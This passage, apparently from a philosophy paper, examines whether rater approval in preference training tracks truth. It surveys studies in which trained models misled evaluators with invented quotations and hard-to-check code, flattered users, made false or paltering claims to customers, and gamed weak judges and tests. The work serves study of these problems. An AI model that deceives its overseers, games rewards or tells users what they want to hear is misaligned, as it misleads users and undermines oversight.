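A defender of R2 can object that this comparison covers only the few minutes a rater spends on a task. The rater also relies on beliefs that other people have tested over a much longer time. If she rejects an answer that says the Sun goes round the Earth, she relies on four centuries of astronomy. In James's terms, much of what she believes is a banknote with plenty of cash behind it, because other people have done the checking. When she looks something up, she gets the result of someone else's years of work in a minute.

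The best argument for R2 concerns raters' verdicts rather than the conditions in which they rate. Rating sessions need not resemble ideal inquiry if raters inherit the results of inquiry that came closer to it. This also supports the reply that truth explains approval. A rater approves "the Earth goes round the Sun" because astronomers found that it does, and astronomers found this because it is true.

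Combining several raters can then help. The mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that if each person is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. But if only 30% of raters know the truth, as with the Wall, a majority of five is right about 16% of the time. Majority voting therefore improves ratings on most common subjects, where inherited knowledge makes raters reliable, but makes them worse where a mistake is popular.

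A comparison can teach a reward model something about truth only if one answer is more accurate than the other. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 pairs, both of a chatbot's answers get a common fact right. The raters may know those facts, but they can express only a preference about style. Their knowledge matters on the remaining 100 pairs, where at least one answer is wrong. Chatbots learn their facts largely from the same public writing that raters learned from, so they will often get questions wrong where that writing is thin, technical or mistaken. Raters who rely on what most people know will probably be less reliable on those 100 pairs than on the 900.

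Companies can respond by hiring people who know more than the public record contains, or who can judge it better. A tax lawyer, for example, may recognise that an answer relies on a rule that changed last year, even though most online articles still describe the old one. Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models available to do the work.

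## What happens when a model is trained hard for approval

Specialists make fewer mistakes than ordinary raters, but a reward model fitted to human choices will still reproduce some human mistakes. How much this matters depends partly on how hard developers train the language model against the reward model. Hard training can turn a modest preference among raters into something the language model does almost every time.

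### How a small preference grows

Training weights each answer by e^(r/β). Because 70 of 100 raters preferred the false answer about the Great Wall, training multiplies the odds of that answer by (7/3)^(1/β). Training pushes harder for approval when the penalty β is smaller.

Suppose the model starts out giving each answer half the time. With β = 1, it ends up giving the false answer 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.5, the odds of the false answer are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, so the model gives it about 84% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1 and the share is over 99.9%, so a reader of the model's answers could not tell that thirty raters had rejected the false one.

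Starting with a more truthful model doesn't help much. At β = 0.1, a model that began by giving the true answer 80% of the time would still end up giving the false one 99.9% of the time. A closer vote helps more, though not when β is very small. If 51 of 100 raters had picked the false answer, a model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the false one about 60% of the time at β = 0.1, and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

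When most raters prefer the true answer, the same arithmetic makes the model more likely to give it. Suppose a model starts by giving the true answer 80% of the time on each of 100 questions. On 90 of them, 70% of raters prefer the true answer, and on the other ten, 70% prefer a popular mistake. Training at β = 0.1 raises the model's expected score from 80 right answers to 90, which a defender of R2 can fairly call an improvement. But before training, the errors were scattered, so a user who got a wrong answer and asked again would usually get the true one. After training, the model makes the same ten mistakes almost every time, and many users will not notice because they believe them too.

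Hard training can also make common an answer that the model hardly ever gave before. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies to a user who believes the story about the Wall, 900 correct her, 99 agree, and one agrees and adds an invented quotation from an astronaut. The rewards are 1 for the correction, 0 for plain agreement and 3 for the quotation, so 88 of 100 raters would prefer the quotation to the correction. At β = 1, the share of false answers falls from 10% to under 5%, and the developers might conclude that training on ratings makes the model more truthful. At β = 0.1, the model gives the invented quotation almost every time.

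Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a kind of answer more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for answers of that kind than for the rest. A few very high scores can dominate the average, so harder training can reverse an effect seen under gentler training. This rule describes an ideal endpoint. The three acknowledge that, in practice, developers fit reward models to limited data and have limited computing power for training.

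### Evaluators who got worse at judging

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which people judged the work of two models from before and after preference training. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

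For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers of the same kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few such tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
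|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were hardly more correct. Each reading question had two options, so the 58.5% in the first row means that evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

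After training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the reading model often invented evidence that had little to do with its answer, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it kept to one option and backed it with invented quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than the training method.

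The models were small, at about seven billion parameters, and are now old. The time limit made the evaluators unusually dependent on the model's output, because three minutes is too short to read a passage of more than 3,000 words. But raters who compare long answers on subjects they don't know are often in much the same position.

These results make R2 harder to defend than figures about raters' accuracy suggest. An estimate that raters pick the better answer 70% or 80% of the time applies to the answers they judged, but R2 has to hold for the answers a model gives after training. Here, training changed the answers in ways that made people less accurate at judging them.

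### A shop assistant trained to please

In the marketplace experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised a customer choosing between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer was a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which talked to the chatbot, bought one product or none, and then chose which of two conversations had given better service. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons to train the chatbots, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

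Another score measured how well each customer's decision served them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. In the run with Llama 2, customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while this score fell below zero, which means that on average they would have done better buying nothing.

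Most of the same team then examined what the trained chatbots were telling customers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. They wrote three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one version the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked it, and in the third the chatbot's information didn't say. A language model then classified what the chatbot claimed. For Llama 3 8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature was:

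| What the chatbot's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers measured the link between information and claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. A test that used only products with the feature would have shown the chatbot becoming more accurate, because it now said yes nearly every time.

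Training also made true but misleading statements more common. The researchers call this paltering, as when a seller praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risk. Before training, paltering lowered the customer's score by about 0.49, other things equal. After training, it lowered the score by 0.89, more than an unsupported claim did. Someone who checked such replies sentence by sentence would find nothing false. For example, a chatbot could tell a user that astronauts have photographed the Great Wall from orbit, and leave her to conclude that they could see it from the Moon.

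The customers in these experiments were simulated by a language model, which may be easier to please than a person. They also had no way to check a claim before they bought. Still, the researchers rewarded conversations that customers liked. They did not ask for lies or reward them as such, but most customers like to hear that the cheapest television has what they want.

### What the chatbot said and what it had registered

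The chatbot might have lost track of the products, or it might have kept track but stopped reporting them accurately. To find out, the researchers asked it separate multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability it gave each option as its "internal belief". They then measured how closely its claims to customers followed these beliefs. The link was much weaker after training, and their index of indifference to truth (1 minus the size of the correlation) rose by 0.285. They conclude that the model was not so much confused about the truth as "uncommitted to reporting it".

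This fits the narrower form of the endorsement objection, which concerns the states that determine what a model says. One state in the chatbot may still have carried the information that a television lacked 8K resolution, and earlier training may have given it that function. But preference training strengthened whatever led the chatbot to say yes, because saying yes pleased customers. On the account of tracking that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, the state carrying that information could be about the television, while the state that led the chatbot to say yes would track the customer's approval. The judges they imagine, who rank answers only by how true they are, would have trained a different chatbot.

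The evidence for a separate internal belief is limited, though, because a multiple-choice answer is still an output. It shows that the model gave the information when the researchers asked in one way and not when a customer asked in another, but it doesn't show where in the network the information was. The chatbot had also been given the product details and only had to read them, whereas a model that has absorbed a popular mistake from its training text may have no separate record of the truth to consult.

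Wen and colleagues tested their programming model with a probe, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity. This kind of probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. The model may have had an internal sign that its program was wrong, and the probe missed it. Or there may have been no such sign, because the training rewarded programs that passed a few tests and did not require the model to distinguish those from correct ones.

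### Telling users what they want to hear

Raters' approval can also depend on what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features and fitted a model to predict which answer people had preferred. It predicted correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, almost as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. With the other features held equal, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

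The best-known case of sycophancy in a released chatbot came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to trials with users, in which the update did well. The users who liked the update were judging one reply at a time, and problems with flattery tend to show only over many conversations.

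Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asks also rates the replies, because a user who shares the misconception will mark down the correction.

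More recent studies suggest that raters are not the main source of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claim. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

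A weak preference may still do harm, because hard training amplifies small differences. If reward depended only on agreeableness, odds of 35.5 to 24.9 would become about 35 to 1 at β = 0.1. Real reward models respond to many features, so no actual case is that simple. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before her question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

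Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by testing whether the models dropped correct answers when a user objected, adopted opinions the user had stated, and flattered people who asked for advice. After the models had been trained to imitate example answers, but before preference training, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. One model, OLMo 3, became 11.7 points more likely to adopt users' opinions in a later stage that used verifiable rewards, which do not depend on anyone's approval.

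Approval may still have influenced these models indirectly, because larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence, and they caution that larger models may behave differently. Their result is compatible with Shapira's, because the multiplication rule describes when training will increase agreement that a model already shows, not where that agreement came from.

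### What is true and what sounds true

If models are sycophantic before any rater sees their answers, they may also have learned from text alone to favour what people generally say. Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 study of evaluators, has since examined this with Wu and other colleagues in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026). They used copies of OLMo 3 that its developers saved during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They gave each copy a list of obviously true and obviously false claims with the right labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. Then they asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned to label claims by whether they sound true would fail this test.

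The copies' answers jumped back and forth between what is true and what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. In a related test, where the worked examples could mislead the model into continuing a number sequence instead of doing a sum, the largest version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers suspect that shallow and deeper ways of answering compete for limited room in the network, though they have not shown this. If they are right, how reliably a model gives true answers when preference training begins depends partly on when its developers stopped pre-training.

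Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether learning to predict text favours truth at all. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 59% of the probability shared between them and every error the generator could have produced. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got about half or slightly less, in models of up to three billion parameters. The models did favour the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov could not explain why. When a consistent false rule was four times as common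 as the truth, the models favoured it in 90% of pairs.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. He also withdrew several stronger conclusions from an earlier version of the paper after he found a better way to measure the effect. He still finds a mild tendency to favour truth over errors that vary at random, but no general protection against errors that agree with one another. Popular mistakes usually do agree, as when people repeat the same story about the Wall.

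Krestnikov's other experiment resembles the one with rainbow-coloured apples. He altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, replacing every mention of France with Japan and every mention of Paris with Tokyo, and trained models on an equal mixture of true and altered text. The altered claims fit together, and the models did not favour the true paragraphs. The objection that training teaches endorsement therefore applies to some extent to pre-training too, where nobody judges the answers but the model learns to predict what people write often enough.

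### What a pragmatist can say

None of the pragmatists would count approval won with an invented quotation as the endorsement that makes a claim true, because that approval would disappear as soon as someone looked for the source. For Misak, an evaluator who approves such an answer is betting that it will stand up to scrutiny, but it won't, because the quotation is invented.

In the reading experiment, the "correct" answer was the one chosen by three to five people who read the passage without a time limit. Wen and colleagues were therefore comparing hurried approval with approval under better conditions, which is close to comparing actual with ideal endorsement. Training moved the model towards answers that won hurried approval, but left it about as far as before from the answers the unhurried readers chose. A pragmatist who accepts R1 can describe this whole result without mentioning correspondence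 to the facts, and should conclude that R2 failed.

She can also point to evidence that further experience repairs some of the damage. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues repeated the training but had the customer judge the chatbot only after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. Customers' actual benefit then rose along with their satisfaction during training, and people in an online study also did better on both measures. James would have approved, since these customers were rating advice after seeing its results. After training on shopping alone, the chatbot that received delayed ratings also gave more truthful answers on a general test of common misconceptions, while the one that received immediate ratings did worse than before training.

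The simulated outcomes came from a language model. The method suits false claims that the customer will later find out are false. She will notice that her new television doesn't have 8K resolution, but delayed ratings would not correct a harmless belief like the one about the Wall.

A model that learns to persuade people can also obstruct the inquiry that is supposed to expose its errors. Code that nobody can follow is harder to check, and invented evidence may do more lasting harm if other people repeat it. Suppose a chatbot writes a charming but invented account of a village dance, its users approve, and local historians copy it until nobody remembers where it came from. If no other record of the dance survives, later historians may have no way to correct the account.

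## Whether better rating procedures come closer to ideal endorsement

A defender of preference training can accept that training a model hard on hurried approval makes people worse at judging its answers, and still argue for a weaker version of R2. On this version, raters fall short of ideal inquirers now, but developers can improve how they collect ratings, and each improvement brings raters' approval closer to ideal endorsement. Peirce and Misak asked only that inquiry keep correcting itself, and never claimed that it had finished, so progress in the right direction may be all that a pragmatist needs.

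The strongest form of the reply is that developers can give raters more of what ideal inquirers have, such as evidence, critics and colleagues to argue with. This relies on the inference that raters who work in better conditions will also give better verdicts.

### Adding evidence

Developers can reward a model for agreeing with documents instead of with a rater's impression. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvidenceRL* for heart diagnoses and American bar exam questions. For the diagnoses, they trained models on 3,700 intensive-care cases and tested them on another 1,000. The model listed five diagnoses for each patient and gave its reasoning. A second model scored whether the patient's record supported or contradicted that reasoning. This score counted twice as much toward the reward as the correctness of the diagnoses.

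Training raised the diagnostic accuracy score of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100. The share of its diagnoses that were both correct and well supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. On the bar exam questions, a somewhat larger model had evidence for 32.8% of its correct answers before training and 67.6% afterwards.

No human rater took part, and the reward included a check against known diagnoses, so we can't attribute all of the gain in accuracy to the documents. The scoring method also uses only the strongest match or conflict with any one part of the record, so a clear confirmation in one place can hide several weaker conflicts elsewhere. The larger limit is that the reward measures agreement with documents. A model trained this way on the ledger from St Mark's Square would learn to report 212 pigeons and cite the ledger, even if the count was wrong.

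Human raters don't always benefit from sources. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports on people who judged whether claims were factual. Those who saw only search results did no better than those who had no help, and the researchers suspect they may have ignored the results. People did much better when they also saw a model's verdict and reasoning, reaching 86% accuracy on the claims the model had judged correctly. But in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance, on questions it got wrong. On those questions, people adopted the model's wrong answer more often than not.

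Lang and Forré propose correcting the ratings afterwards instead. In one early experiment, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only hovering in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could credit the good rating to grasping the ball, which the evaluators wanted, rather than to hovering in front of it. The method is an attempt to infer from actual endorsement what better-informed people would endorse. So far it is only a theory, and it requires someone who can tell what the hand really did. In the Great Wall example, the developers would have to know that the answer was inaccurate and that the rater approved it because she thought it was accurate.

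### Adding criticism

In debate, as AI researchers use the term, two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a mistake alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. Habermas and Longino wanted criticism from people who see things differently, and debate supplies at least one critic for every answer.

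In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with three kinds of reward. In the simplest, a weaker model judged each solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic who attacked the solution, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the third version, a program compared the final answer with the correct one.

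Without a critic, the solver learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. The best accuracy during training was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the program, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the program. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

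They also had to limit the length of the critic's criticisms. In preliminary runs without a word limit, these grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain its criticisms. They think a critic that learns to manipulate the judge is probably the normal result of such training unless developers take steps to prevent it. The experiment had no human judges, and every problem had a single correct answer.

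In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved a judge's verdicts when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. They used code and logic puzzles to compare a judge who heard only the model defending its answer with one who also heard a critic. Adding the critic improved verdicts in the three of five pairings of models that met both conditions, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues say five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding fits Peirce's distinction between authority and science, since a judge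 who accepts a criticism because a critic made it is still relying on authority.

Debate has also helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims on subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. By design, about half began with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of a strong model. Among those who questioned a single model arguing for one answer, accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, well within chance. Ordinary rating is more like the single-model condition, because the rater reads a persuasive answer that nobody opposes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate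 and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

The direction is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model that learned from these judges would still learn many mistakes.

Debate also has mathematical guarantees, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that some of them treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Under these guarantees, a debate needs only a few human judgments to catch a claim that conflicts with what people would judge. This is useful if the judgments are right. If most people would say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, even a perfect debate of this kind would support that false claim.

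### Adding participants

Raters usually work alone, whereas Habermas's ideal discussion is open to everyone. The best-known attempt to combine language models with group discussion is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in 2024. One model drafts statements for a group whose members disagree, and a second predicts how far the members will endorse each draft. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the team tested the system in April and May 2023 on a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

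Members also ended up less divided. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. Longino might have welcomed the extra weight, since a good objection can come from one person.

The second model is effectively a reward model, since it predicts what a group will endorse. The study shows that people can find common ground with its help, but it does not test whether what they agree on is true. The philosopher Volpe objected in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas, who did not think that discussion should aim at consensus. On this reading, a system that searches for the statement most likely to win agreement replaces the exchange of reasons with a prediction of its result.

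Wider participation has practical limits too. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, and points out that people must otherwise keep reading, writing and returning to the discussion. A deliberation also lacks the objections of people who stay away, and another study found that 1,850 German participants were less willing to join one if AI ran it.

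Carro and colleagues tested whether discussion makes groups more accurate. Two to four people read the same debate, judged it separately, and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion, so talking did not improve accuracy. The members had all read the same arguments, and strangers with at most ten minutes to talk probably had little new evidence to give one another. Combining individual answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

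They also ran panels of models, instructing each model to begin with either a true or a false general belief about the subject. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. In panels where most members began with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Members in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered members changed their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong.

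Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, each judge with an invented background, did better. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, and outnumbered judges now changed their minds more often when they were wrong (27.8%) than when they were right (11.1%). This gives some support to Longino's view that criticism needs different points of view, although the judges were models that had been told what to believe.

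### Correction by something other than opinion

Rating procedures that add evidence, critics or colleagues still depend on a judge's opinion. Tests, proofs and experiments can reward or penalise a model without one. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the program that compared final answers with the correct ones produced the most accurate model, at 77.3%. Such checks are the closest that training comes to Peirce's requirement that something our thinking does not affect should settle our beliefs.

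The program checked only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning could still earn full marks. The model's reward was also noticeably higher on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, and the gap was larger with the program than with the judge. Tests can also be a poor measure of what developers want. In Wen and colleagues' study, models learned to write code that passed two simple tests without being correct.

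Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks how strongly a model's routes to the world constrain what it says. A route is any way facts can affect an answer, such as perception, measurement, records or running code. Coelho Mollo and Millière had asked whether a model's states can be about the world. Reynolds does not dispute their answer, but points out that a system can represent the world and still have no way to discover that it has done so wrongly.

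Suppose that a model learned from its training text how many people live in a town. The town's clerks counted the residents and corrected their mistakes, and the effects of those corrections may survive in the model. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. If the town grows after training ends, however, the change can't reach the model's answer. A model that looks up the current register has a live route, and could correct itself. What matters is the whole arrangement, including the model, its tools and any person who checks its work. For such an arrangement to be able to correct a fresh mistake, it has to meet five conditions, at least to some degree:

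- The relevant facts can reach it.
- It can notice when an answer conflicts with them.
- The check does not simply repeat the mistake that produced the answer.
- The conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The arrangement can then change the answer for the better, and in time.

Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer attached to a monitor that compares its readings with an independent standard. If the monitor raises a correct alarm and everyone ignores it, the setup meets every condition except the last, and the reading stays wrong.

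A test or proof checker can meet all five during training, but only for the things it tests. As Reynolds puts it, a model that learned arithmetic against a checker "still can't tell you whether today's figure is right". Training on rater approval instead targets what raters approve, which is itself a fact that a model can become very good at tracking. Reynolds describes sycophancy as a case in which a system accurately tracks the wrong thing, which restates the endorsement objection. Ratings can correct a model about the world only if the raters check its answers against the world, for example by consulting records or seeing what happened when somebody acted on the answer.

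This gives the defender a clearer idea of which improvements to seek. Reynolds predicts, for instance, that looking up records should help a medical chatbot with questions about guidelines but do much less for questions about a particular patient, which need a measurement. Reynolds proposes experiments but has so far run only simulations to check the method of analysis. Reynolds also leaves open what truth is, so a correspondence theorist can accept the five conditions as easily as Peirce could.

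### When models reward one another for agreeing

Some procedures try to do without outside correction by rewarding models for agreeing with other models, on the principle that honest witnesses who cannot confer will tell much the same story. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) traces the idea to methods for paying crowds of people whose reports nobody can check. The simplest method, which pays people whenever their reports match, fails because they earn the most by all reporting the same thing, whatever they saw.

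The psychologist Dražen Prelec found a better method in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In the example of the 100 raters and the Great Wall, the 70 who think it visible from the Moon might expect 10% of raters to disagree with them, while the 30 who know better might expect only 20% to agree with them. The average prediction for the true answer, using the geometric mean as Prelec does, is then about 12%. Since 30% gave that answer, it is surprisingly common. The false answer got 70%, less than the predicted 87% or so. A method that picked the surprisingly common answer would therefore choose the true one, although most raters rejected it.

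This improves on majority voting and uses only the raters' opinions. But it works here because 30 of the raters had learned the truth somewhere and knew that it was unpopular. In the village library of 1930, all twelve people believed the encyclopaedia, so there was no informed minority for the method to find.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to language models. One model answers questions, and three others, the judges, separately label each answer correct or incorrect. The system rewards each judge according to how its labels relate to those of the other judges, and adjusts the judges over several rounds to increase their rewards. The majority label then serves as the answering model's reward.

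To calculate the pay for a pair of judges, the system divides the answers into two batches. For each batch, it multiplies the number of answers both judges called correct by the number both called incorrect. It then subtracts the number only the first judge called correct times the number only the second called correct. Finally, it multiplies the results for the two batches. A judge who says "correct" every time earns nothing, because the judges never both call an answer incorrect, and the other judge is never alone in calling one correct, so both products are zero. This removes the incentive to give uninformative ratings.

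The method worked well on three of the four question sets. The panel's majority scored 87.0% on hard school science questions, where the best single judge scored 82.9%, and 70.7% on a broad test of knowledge, where the best single judge scored 62.7%. On graduate-level questions with four options each, it scored 22.5%, which was better than the other methods but below the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to factual question answering.

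Chen and colleagues call a judge "truthful" if it reports what it actually concludes. In Habermas's terms, their method rewards sincerity, and a sincere judge can be wrong. The guarantee that honest reporting earns the highest reward also assumes that, given the true answer, one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's. They think this holds naturally because the judges work separately, but models that never communicate can still have learned the same mistakes from the same text. Two of the three judges belonged to the Qwen family of models, as did the model they were judging.

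For example, suppose judges A and B call an answer correct if it sounds true, and 25 of the 50 answers in each batch sound true. They agree completely, so each batch gives 25 × 25 = 625, and each judge earns 625², or 390,625, from the other. Judge C looks things up and, in each batch, rejects five answers that sound true but are false, such as the one about the Wall. C and A then agree on 20 correct and 25 incorrect answers, which gives 20 × 25 = 500 for each batch and 500², or 250,000, in all. Counting both partners, A earns 640,625 and C earns 500,000. C therefore earns 22% less than A or B, and is outvoted on every answer that sounds true but is false.

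Current models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. If three judges as accurate as that one made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident and wrong. A panel of three large language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

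Agreement among models can count as inquiry when their mistakes are mostly independent and at least some of them have a way to find out about the subject. Peirce's comparison of good reasoning to a cable also depends on independence, because fibres that all come from one source will break together. Mathematics is the best case, since a model can check a proof line by line without contact with the outside world. For a question about the Wall, models that have all read the same travel books can only repeat what the books say. Using models from different developers may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence if they learned from much the same public writing.

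### Improving one condition and leaving the rest

All this evidence shows that procedures can get better, but it does not show that better conditions generally lead to better verdicts. There is a well-known reason to doubt that they do. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, it may do worse by meeting the others. Economists call this the problem of second best. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the mistake of assuming that meeting more of the ideal conditions must bring a better result. He has also argued that when some people have too much power in a discussion, others may do better to disrupt it than to behave as they would in an ideal one.

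To see how the problem could arise in rating, suppose a rater judges 100 answers, 80 true and 20 false. Working alone from what she knows, she accepts 72 of the true answers and rejects 10 of the false ones, so she judges 82 correctly.

Now suppose that she can look things up but has time to do so for only half the answers. She judges those 50 correctly and 82% of the rest, for a total of 91. If she also has a critic who objects to every answer, she needs to check only the objections, which is quicker, so she has time to check all 100 and judges them all correctly.

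Finally, suppose she has the critic but no sources. The critic finds a plausible objection to every false answer and to half of the true ones. She can't tell whether these objections are sound, so she rejects every answer that receives one, which includes all 20 false answers and 40 true ones. She also rejects four true answers that she already doubted, so she is right about only 56.

| | Without a critic | With a critic |
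|---|---|---|
| Without sources | 82 | 56 |
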